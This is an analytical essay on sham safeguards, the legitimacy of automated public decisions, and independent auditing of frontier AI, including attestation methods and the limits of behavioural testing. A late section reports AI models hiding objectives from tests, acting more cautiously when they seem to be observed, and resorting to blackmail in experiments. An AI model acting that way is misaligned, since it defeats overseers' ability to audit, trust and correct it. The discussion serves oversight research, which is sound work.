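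People may lose trust when they discover that a safeguard is empty. The British experiment that described a sham review gives this some support. Cruise is the nearest real example, but its permits depended on a regulator that investigates crashes and can demand information. Most people who accept an AI system because of a company's pledge or an employer's audit never get an investigator's report, so their trust may survive a failure they don't hear about.

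## Whether acceptance based on a mistaken belief confers legitimacy

If claimants never learn that the benefits office's review catches almost no errors, they may keep accepting the office's decisions for years. The system would then have perceived legitimacy. Whether their acceptance also helps make the system rightful depends on what acceptance is supposed to contribute to legitimacy.

### Consent to a misunderstood risk

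Medical ethics offers a reason to think that acceptance based on a mistaken belief confers no legitimacy. A patient's consent permits a surgeon to do what would otherwise be an assault, but only if the patient understands the main facts. Suppose a patient agrees to let a trainee operate because the hospital says that a senior surgeon will supervise, but the senior surgeon is in another building during the operation. The patient has not consented to the unsupervised operation that took place. Not every mistake invalidates consent. A patient who is wrong about the surgeon's age has still consented, unless knowing the correct age would have changed the decision.

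Acceptance can also be evidence that a risk is tolerable, because people who understand a risk and accept it presumably think it worth taking. In the earlier example, a good reviewer left 20 errors in 1,000 claims and a poor one left 180. If claimants accept the system because they imagine it has the good reviewer, their acceptance shows that they would tolerate errors in 2 per cent of claims, but not that they would tolerate errors in 18 per cent. This is true whether the office lied to them or they presumed that the review was good, although the office is more to blame if it lied.

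Surgery is an imperfect comparison because a patient can refuse an operation. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, point out that people often have to use public services whether or not they want AI involved. Most benefit claimants never consent individually, so there is no individual consent for a false announcement to invalidate. The office relies instead on the law and public support, but it can still mistake that support for evidence that people tolerate the risk.

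### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Laux and colleagues mainly criticize how the European Commission used the word "trustworthy" in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal banned systems with "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". A system that passed an assessment before going on sale would count as trustworthy, and in many cases its developer could carry out that assessment. The adopted Act still requires suppliers to judge that the remaining risks are acceptable.

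They object that this treats trustworthiness as something a system either has or lacks on the day it goes on sale. In their view, an institution has to keep earning it through controls, communication and accountability while the system is in use. The proposal also leaves the decision about acceptable risk to experts, who may see a technology very differently from the public. A supplier might decide, without asking anyone who depends on the money, that wrongly refusing 18 per cent of claims is acceptable.

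Public trust can't easily correct the supplier's judgement, because trust may affect which risks people find acceptable. Research on other technologies finds that trust and acceptance are strongly correlated, though it isn't clear which causes which. If people accept a risk because they trust the regulator, the regulator can't cite their acceptance as independent proof that the risk is acceptable. Laux and colleagues also warn that a developer could raise trust in the short run by installing ineffective human oversight.

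*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more favourable account of the law. Ordinary people can't assess an AI system themselves, so they need a substitute, such as the CE marking on high-risk systems, and regulators oversee the certification behind it. This fairly answers the view that claimants should judge the software for themselves, but it makes their trust only as well founded as the certification. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* adds that the Act sets no explicit goal for people's trust, so a supplier could presumably comply with it while the public trusted its system far too much.

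### When reassurance helps people

Schneier defends security theater for people who are safer than they feel, and who may therefore avoid something that would help them. After widely reported poisonings in the 1980s, many Americans were afraid of over-the-counter medicines. Manufacturers introduced tamper-resistant packaging. A poisoner with a syringe could easily defeat it, but it brought people's fear closer to the actual risk, which was minimal. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, National Guard troops stood in American airports with no bullets in their guns. Schneier thinks they did nothing for security, but that putting them there to reassure nervous travellers was "probably the right thing to do".

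The benefits office could make a strong argument of this kind. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit, but 100 of them don't apply because they dislike software deciding their claims. The software wrongly refuses 20 per cent of applicants, and everyone who appeals wins. The office announces a review that does nothing, and all 100 apply. It pays 80 of them at once and 5 of the other 20 after they appeal, so 85 people gain.

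The announcement also makes the other 900 less likely to appeal. The software wrongly refuses 180 of them, and the share who appeal falls from 40 to 25 per cent, so 27 people lose money they would otherwise have received. Overall, 58 more people get what they are owed. (The customers in the German bank experiment who heard about a banker also seem to have gained on average, mainly by avoiding losses.)

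The announcement is welcome if only the number of people paid matters. But the 27 never agreed to lose money so that others could gain, and they lost it because they believed the office. The office could also have reached many of the 100 honestly, by explaining that applications are free and appeals usually succeed. One reader of Schneier's essay similarly argued in the comments that education can correct an exaggerated fear as well as theater can. Honest reassurance might work less well, since facts don't always calm people, and the office would then have to choose between being honest and reaching more of them.

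Schneier's argument also requires whoever offers the reassurance to know that the danger is small. Hospitals know how rarely babies are abducted, but an office that has never measured its error rate doesn't know whether claimants are too frightened or not frightened enough. People can also keep feeling safe after the real threat has grown. In *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, Glaskowsky (2008) reports that an audience member raised this problem at one of Schneier's talks. Glaskowsky broadly agrees with Schneier's defence but calls security theater "still a kind of fraud".

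Schneier himself considers most security theater a bad trade-off. Even when it is a good one, its benefit to people justifies it, not their acceptance. If the announcement in the benefits office is defensible, it is because 58 more people are paid, and this defense would hold even if nobody had asked claimants what they thought of the system.

### Other purposes of a human reviewer

A review that fails to correct errors may still serve another purpose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons lawmakers might want a human involved in automated decisions. The table applies them to the official who has ninety seconds for each file.

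| Purpose of the human | Could the ninety-second review serve it? |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors and bias | Rarely, since the official can't read the file |
| Stepping in when the system breaks down | Possibly, as the official may notice that it has refused every claim since noon |
| Giving reasons for the decision | Only if the official knows the reasons |
| Respecting the claimant's dignity | Doubtful, if respect requires attention |
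| Being accountable for the result | Not fairly, without time to form a judgement |
| Slowing the system down | Yes, because it can't issue refusals faster than officials sign them |
| Connecting the system with its users | Only if claimants can speak to the official |
| Preserving human jobs | Yes |
| Showing that something has been done | Yes, whether or not it helps anyone |

An official whose review misses nearly every individual error might still protect claimants by stopping a disastrous software update on its first morning, which could matter more to them than a slightly lower error rate. However, Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in such systems are there mainly to show that something has been done.

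Dignity is the hardest purpose to assess. On one view, leaving an important decision about someone to a machine treats that person as an object, and a human's involvement is respectful in itself. A more modest view is that the human shows respect by doing something, such as considering unusual circumstances or hearing an objection. The ninety-second review fails on the second view. It probably fails on the first too, because pretending to have considered a claimant's case does not show respect. The plaintiff who told her story to a judge in an empty courtroom was in a better position because the judge did listen to her, even if she misunderstood the hearing's purpose.

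Providing accountability for a system can harm the person who does it. Crootof and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone", coined by M.C. Elish, for a human who absorbs the blame for a system's failure and so protects the system and the people who designed or bought it. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. Its captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let the crew transfer steering control by accident. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. An official who signs forty refusals a day could be equally exposed to blame for a system's failures.

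The argument from other purposes is therefore sound, but it justifies a review only for the purposes the review serves. It might be honest to tell claimants that, in the ninety-second review, an official can stop the system if it breaks down. Telling them that an official reviews every decision leads them to expect much more, and their acceptance would still rest on that mistake.

### Democratic authority

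A defender of the office could also reply that its right to use the system never depended on what claimants believed about the review. People disagree about which risks are worth taking, and somebody has to decide for everyone. An elected legislature has the authority to do so, and even a technically excellent safeguard gives nobody that authority. Few laws would survive if false beliefs among voters were enough to invalidate them, since voters always hold some.

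In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts that voting and public deliberation can give officials legitimate authority. But he argues that a public institution must also be competent at its job, so incompetent overseers weaken its legitimacy even if it gained its authority properly.

The office's legitimacy also depends heavily on what the legislature approved. If it authorised automated decisions subject to human review, an office whose reviewers sign everything is doing something the legislature did not authorise. The office would have a much better claim if the legislature knew the review would be cursory, debated it and approved it anyway. Its claim is weakest if its officials misled the legislature about the review, because they would then be relying on permission they had obtained by deception.

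### Whether acceptance would survive disclosure

One way to judge such cases is to ask whether people would still accept the system if they knew how well the safeguard worked. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for politics in 1795, under which a policy is unjust if making it public would defeat it. Parents who learned that the hospital's ankle tags hardly change an already tiny risk would probably still let the nurses take the baby for tests, even if they felt less calm. The benefits office would probably fail the test, judging by the British experiment in which most people who read about a sham review wanted the state to use less AI.

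It is often unclear whether people would accept a system if they knew the facts, partly because their answer depends on how the agency describes those facts. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without a human were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. The agency could truthfully say that errors were less than half as common with human review, or that nearly half of the reviewed accusations were false. Claimants might accept the system after hearing the first statement and reject it after hearing the second, so a fair disclosure would have to include both.

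Disclosure can also reduce trust in a good safeguard. Laux and colleagues mention that the British government had to give Parliament annual reports on animal experiments. The reports were meant to make research more trustworthy, but seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. A claimant who reads that the software wrongly refuses 2 per cent of claims might be alarmed, not knowing that officials working alone wrongly refuse 10 per cent. Some people have good reason to doubt an accurate disclosure, because earlier assurances from the same institutions proved worthless to people like them.

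Acceptance that survives disclosure can also be a poor guide to legitimacy. Someone who needs the money for rent may put up with an 18 per cent error rate because there is no alternative. A majority may also accept errors that mostly harm other people. Laux and colleagues describe research on predicting reoffending in which respondents thought it worse to miss a future offender than to wrongly label someone as one. Many legal systems take nearly the opposite view in criminal trials, where they treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one.

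In practice, the office usually doesn't know how well its review works, so it has no figure to disclose. If claimants would not accept the system after being told, "An official checks every decision, but we have never tested whether this helps," the office has a reason to test the review before relying on their support. The disclosure test is therefore better at showing that acceptance doesn't count than that it does.

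### Institutionalised distrust

Few claimants will read a report on reviewers' error rates, so a standard requiring every claimant to be well informed would be impossible to meet. Laux instead proposes designing institutions that don't rely on anyone's competence or good faith. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who called it the "paradox of democracy". Elections, courts and the separation of powers are designed on the assumption that people in office may abuse their position, and because these protections exist, citizens can reasonably trust the government.

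Laux reduces Sztompka's twelve democratic principles to six for the oversight of AI. At the benefits office they might work as follows:

- **Justification:** the office has to produce evidence that its reviewers catch errors.
- **Periodical mandates:** outside auditors serve for a limited time, so that they don't become too close to the office.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide the most serious cases together.
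- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single body controls the decisions and all the checks on them.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** claimants can appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency:** the office publishes its reviewers' test results in a form that ordinary people can understand.

These principles can conflict. Frequently replacing auditors keeps them independent but removes those who have learned how the system works. Group decisions help only under some conditions. If three reviewers each have a 60 per cent chance of spotting an error and judge independently, a majority will spot it about 65 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority's chance falls to about 35 per cent. Reviewers who all face the same daily target are likely to miss the same errors, which would make a group even less useful.

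Where distrust is institutionalised, a claimant who has never heard of the auditors can still have well-placed trust if an auditor would detect a sham review and a court could make the office fix it. The claimant's belief that the review works would then not be true merely by luck, because somebody with the power to act would probably have found out if it were false.

The checks can also be ineffective. Under the Commission's proposal, developers could choose and pay the outside body that assessed their system, and Laux and colleagues warn that it might go easy on them to win repeat business. They also argue that being able to hold someone to account doesn't justify trust unless somebody actually does it. In New York, the department that could penalise employers under the hiring law mostly waited for complaints.

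## How outsiders can verify a safeguard

The benefits office can keep its promise that "an official reviews every decision" with almost any review, including one that lasts ninety seconds. To check the safeguard, an outsider needs claims that could turn out to be false. Here are four that might replace the promise, with invented thresholds:

| Claim | How an outsider could check it | How the office could meet it without protecting anyone |
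|---|---|---|
| Reviewers correct at least 60 per cent of wrong decisions | Slip files with known errors into the normal workload and count the corrections | Overturn nearly everything |
| Reviewers overturn at most 5 per cent of correct decisions | Slip in files that the software decided correctly | Approve nearly everything |
| At least half of all reviews last 12 minutes or more | Read the logs of the case-handling software | Leave files open on the screen |
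| Reviewers can overrule the software on their own authority | Follow overturned decisions through to payment, and see how managers treat reviewers who often overrule | Grant the power on paper and punish its use |

The first two claims are informative only when taken together. Suppose the software gets 200 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. Reviewers who just meet both thresholds leave 80 of those errors uncorrected and add 40 of their own, so the total falls from 200 to 120. The claims about time and authority don't show that the review protects anyone, but they are easy to check every week. If reading times suddenly halve, the catch rate has probably fallen too.

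Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, with software that inserts images of weapons into pictures of real bags. An auditor at the benefits office could use old claims with the names changed, so that no real claimant would lose money if a reviewer missed the error. Claims settled on appeal are convenient because the right answer is known, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed and challenged, so a panel of experienced officials could also rework a random sample of other claims from scratch. The planted files have to look ordinary, or reviewers will check them carefully and hurry through the rest.

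A small test can easily mislead. If reviewers correct only half of errors on average, they still have a 25 per cent chance of correcting at least 12 of 20 planted errors and appearing to meet a 60 per cent threshold. With 200 planted errors, their chance of correcting at least 120 is about 0.3 per cent.

### Who measures, and what follows a failure

The office shouldn't run this test on itself. A national audit body could choose the files, run the test and publish the results without the office's permission. It should publish counts as well as a verdict, for example that reviewers corrected 131 of 200 planted errors and overturned 14 of 400 correct decisions. It should also list any earlier tests the office failed and any types of claim the test left out.

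Approval could last a year. It could end sooner if the office changes the software, cuts the number of reviewers or raises their daily target, because any of these changes could reduce a careful review to ninety seconds.

The consequences of failing a test need to be set in advance. One option is to let the software keep approving claims but not refuse any until the office passes a new test, so that eligible people don't wait longer because of the office's failure. The office might also have to reopen every refusal since the last test it passed. If it refuses 1,000 claims a month and fails six months after that test, it would have to reopen 6,000. The prospect of that much work gives the office a good reason to pay for proper reviews, but also a reason to hide a bad result, much as Anthropic's promise to pause created pressure to declare its models safe. This is another reason for someone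 outside the office to do the measuring.

### Auditing a frontier AI company

The companies that build the most capable AI models make broad claims about them, for instance that a model won't help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Outsiders can check few of these claims from public documents. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that independent auditors check them using confidential information. Some of its nearly 50 contributors have a stake in the proposal because they work for organisations that already test AI systems or products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

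The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse of AI;
- unintended behaviour by an AI system;
- theft of models or user data;
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

An auditor would check the company's own claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and good industry practice. The audit would cover the whole company, partly because a model can cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it.

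Auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, and records of how the company makes decisions and allocates computing power. They would also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception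 by the company, so a company might pass any audit available today by lying. Such an audit is still useful because lying in response to an auditor's specific questions is riskier than publishing a vague promise, but readers should know what level the audit reached.

The paper also proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that findings expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, since a change to a model can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days. To keep auditors independent, it recommends that they disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

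### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave.
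2. An internal team checks that the controls operate as intended.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

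| | *Frontier AI Auditing* | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Independent experts, under an accreditation scheme | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no stated qualifications |
| What they assess | Four kinds of risk across the company | Whether the company's controls work |
| Who gets the results | The board and executives, sometimes regulators, with a summary for the public | A committee of the company's board |
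| How often | Periodic deep audits, reviews after major changes and continuous monitoring | No timetable beyond hiring the auditor |
| Why companies would take part | Pressure from insurers and government buyers, among others | A voluntary promise |

The accord is better than a promise to have controls, because it has an outsider check whether they work. But it is hard to say what counts as working, since a filter that blocks one dangerous request in ten may be operating exactly as its designers expected. The deadlines also let companies hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls being audited. The companies will then develop further standards themselves at regular meetings.

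The government argues that the companies know the technology best. "These people are not 12-year-olds," a White House official told Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, adding that companies that consider the danger so dire are free to hold back their own models. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to these measures without waiting for a law, although the accord says that a law may eventually make sense.

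A more practical argument for the accord is that the realistic alternative to a voluntary audit in 2027 may have been no audit, since few people expected Congress to act soon when Curi wrote. Lawmakers could also learn from the first audits what a binding standard should contain. But these reasons justify a trial period better than leaving the standard to the companies for good. The official's point about restraint is weaker, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

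Critics mostly object that nobody can make the companies keep their word. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI and contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Curi shortly before the signing that the companies' voluntary efforts were good but depended on "their goodwill".

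### Who pays and who checks the auditor

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or choose a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case for rules, partly because careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

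Both of these critics have a commercial interest in rules on qualifications. Desai runs Schellman, an accredited assurance firm, and the second commentary comes from a professional auditor. Such rules would increase demand for firms like theirs and might keep out newer competitors. But anyone can confirm the gap they describe by reading two pages. Readers can reasonably accept that the gap exists and still examine the proposed rules more closely, especially if only existing firms could qualify.

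Accreditation and good intentions don't fully remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that auditors chosen and paid by the factories systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

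Because the changes came as a package, the experiment doesn't show how much a central fund would achieve by itself. Pollution is also much easier to measure a second time than the safety of an AI model. Still, the six companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, a similar arrangement that would need no new science. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

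It also recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accountants of companies listed on American stock exchanges. This body would be a non-profit that could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

However, government involvement doesn't guarantee independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American government's AI testing centre, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants companies to "press ahead" might not welcome a damning test result.

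People who can test frontier models tend to know the people who build them. Curi reports that one of METR's lead investigators of an OpenAI incident is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says the appointment came after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier companies. AI companies reply that the field has always been small and that former employees are well placed to judge a model. Both points can be true, so waiting periods and disclosure are more practical than a ban on anyone with connections.

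Outside evaluators may also lose some independence when they get the access they need to verify a safeguard. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

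Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from a report, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strict, since a report that explained exactly how to break into a company would be dangerous to publish. A second outsider could read the full version and check that each deletion had a proper reason.

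Evaluators may get less access than companies first suggest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme looks much more restrictive. Even full access only gives evaluators the chance to collect evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) implies.

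### Proof from secure hardware

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. An auditor and an AI company each have something to hide during a test. The company doesn't want to hand over its model, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, because the company could train the model to answer them. Schnabl and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its owner is not supposed to be able to read. In outline, it works as follows:

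1. The auditor and the company agree on a testing program and record its *fingerprint*, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program.
2. The sealed environment loads the program. The hardware signs a statement giving the program's fingerprint, so both sides can check that it is the one they agreed on.
3. The company sends its model and the auditor sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the sealed environment can read them.
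4. The program puts the questions to the model and releases the score with the model's fingerprint. The hardware signs both.
5. Later, a customer's device can ask for a signed statement that the service is running a model with the same fingerprint.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and used it to run standard tests on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. Showing customers that they are using the model the auditor tested is especially valuable, because an ordinary audit report can't do this.

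The signature is only as reliable as the hardware that produces it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server could extract such signing keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A company that wanted to fake its own audit would already have that access. The test should therefore run on machines that neither the company nor the auditor controls.

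A matching fingerprint also verifies only the model, not the rest of the product. If the company adds new instructions, removes a filter or lets the model use a customer's email account, the risk may be very different even though the model is unchanged. The audit would have to fingerprint the instructions, filters and permissions too.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a particular model gave a particular answer without any sealed hardware and without revealing the model. The company first publishes a *commitment*, C, to the model's weights, W. This works like a sealed envelope, in that the company can't change the weights later and nobody else can read them. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the company then proves that

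there are weights W such that Commit(W) = C and Model(W, *x*) = *y*.

To do this, it translates the model's calculation into a very long list of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing W. Faking a proof would require breaking the cryptography. For a whole audit, the company would prove the calculation behind every answer and then prove that it had added up the score correctly.

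The main obstacle is the time it takes to compute a proof. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. At that rate, a test with 1,000 questions would take a single machine about ten days. An auditor could accept that delay, but a chat service could not spend 15 minutes proving each reply. Without a proof for each reply, a company could commit to a cautious model for the audit and give its customers a different one.

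| Method | What it proves | What the outsider relies on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in secure hardware | An agreed test ran on a particular model and produced this score | The chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine | Whether the test measures safety |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gave this answer | The cryptography | Whether customers get the same model, and whether the test measures safety |
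| Planted errors in a human review | Reviewers corrected this share of known errors | The auditor's honesty and skill | Whether the planted errors resemble real ones |

Neither technical method can show that a test is good, since a company could prove that its model scored 98 per cent on a set of easy questions.

These methods also can't show whether an official at the benefits office read a file. The office could use a simpler version of the same idea by publishing a fingerprint of its review log every evening. Outsiders would then notice if it later deleted embarrassing entries, although it could still write false ones.

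### What tests of behaviour cannot show

Most safety tests examine what a model does when someone gives it a task. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments now expect these tests to support claims that the tests can't support. Suppose one model has no hidden objective, while another has one and conceals it whenever it detects a test. Both produce the same results, so an auditor can't use the results to tell them apart.

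They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent people can't repeat the check under similar conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind for the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a system is biased against a group or has a dangerous ability. These tests are less suited to showing that something is absent, such as deception or a hidden objective.

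The same objection applies to explanations. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but doesn't specify how accurate the interpretation has to be or how to check it. A picture that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on could satisfy a lenient reading of the rule without showing the overseer what actually caused the answer.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to who is testing them. According to Krywko, the research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, and they don't show that any model was hiding an objective. However, newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they have recognised the user, as older ones sometimes did, which makes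 the problem harder to detect.

One reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that a model may not hide its objective perfectly, so passing a test can still be evidence that it has no hidden objective. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. The table shows how far a clean result should change this estimate, assuming that the test never raises a false alarm.

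| Share of hidden objectives that the test would expose | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Half | 2.6% |
| Nine in ten | 0.5% |

This reply is correct, but auditors rarely know which row they are in. They can get some idea by planting a fault themselves, as in the benefits office. Seth and Sankarapu describe a game in which one group gave a model a hidden objective and other teams tried to find out what it was. Teams with tools for studying the model's internal workings did much better than a team that had no access to the data. The tools weren't the only difference between the teams, so the game doesn't show how much the tools alone helped. A test that finds planted objectives may still miss one that arose by accident, but it gives the auditor a measured success rate to start from.

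Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to use tools that read a model's internal activity alongside tests of behaviour, and want to limit how much weight the law gives to behaviour alone. In one study they cite, simple detectors of this kind caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. When deception is rare, however, most flagged responses will be honest. If 100 out of 100,000 responses are deceptive, the detector finds at least 95 of them but also flags 999 honest ones, about ten false alarms for every real case. It would still be useful for deciding which responses a person should examine. As Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge, though, methods for reading models' internal workings are not yet mature enough to close the gap left by behavioural tests, and outside auditors seldom get the access these methods need.

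A second reply is that a safeguard can reduce harm even if nobody knows what a model is like inside. In experiments that Seth and Sankarapu discuss, models sometimes resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and giving them a way to escalate the problem made this much less common. Seth and Sankarapu regard such controls as compensating for a flaw that remains in the model. A large and reliable reduction in harm may be enough for someone deciding whether to deploy the model, as long as the controls also work in situations the researchers didn't try. That condition is hard to meet for a model with wide access to other systems, and easier for one that only drafts letters.

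Chiodo suggests observing models without giving them any sign that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor can test for foreseeable dangers before release and also sample ordinary use to find the rest.

More ordinary weaknesses may matter just as much. Eric Syphard of Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for its clients, told Curi that many tests leave out basics such as how much a model's answers vary when a request is reworded. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a specialist for every role on the development team, and there are few such people. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the field's science and independence. Any audits under the accord that start in early 2027 will therefore probably be better at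 finding missing controls than at proving that a model is safe.

These limits don't weaken the case for testing human review. The benefits office claims that its reviewers correct a certain share of errors. This is a claim about behaviour, so an auditor can test it directly by planting errors. The reviewers might behave better when they suspect a test, but hiding a planted file among thousands of real ones is easier than disguising a test from a very capable model.

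### Results for people who will not read an audit

Most claimants will never read an audit report, so they need to get the result another way. The simplest is to include it in the refusal letter: "In our last independent test, in March, officials corrected 65 out of 100 wrong decisions and missed 35. If you think yours is wrong, you can appeal free of charge." This tells claimants about the failures as well as the successes, when the test was done, that the test was independent, and what they can do. It might lead more of them to appeal, which would be good if the review really misses about a third of the errors.

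For consumer products, a label is more practical, but the label experiments suggest that people may trust a mark without knowing what it covers, and may not treat its absence as a warning. Food hygiene ratings in Wales avoid the second problem. Inspectors give each restaurant a score from 0 to 5, and the restaurant has to display it even if it is bad. A similar label for AI could show a score, the test date and the expiry date, with a link to the full report. It should also name the risk tested, so that nobody mistakes a data security rating for a rating of the accuracy of medical advice.

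Claimants can also rely on people who do read reports. A welfare adviser who learns that reviewers miss most errors in disability claims can tell every client with such a claim to appeal. A journalist can compare offices, and an insurer can charge more to a company that fails an audit.

Making permission to deploy depend on the results is the surest way to protect people who never hear about them, but it is still unusual. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, but an audit can be compulsory without anything depending on its result. New York's law on hiring software, for example, requires an annual audit but sets no minimum score. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside assessments of the most powerful models. According to Seth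 and Sankarapu, the law that replaced it, SB 53, relies on disclosure and incident reporting instead.

California can suspend a driverless car company's permits when the company's safeguards fail, as it did with Cruise. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be assessed before they go on sale, although many suppliers can do the assessment themselves.

Governments can use purchasing contracts to set a minimum catch rate for human review of the systems they buy, without passing a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends putting audit requirements into public contracts, with stricter ones for uses such as health and defence. Nevada's contract for its unemployment-appeals tool already sets an accuracy standard for the draft rulings. The state could also set a minimum share of wrong drafts that its referees must catch, and stop using the tool if they fall below it.
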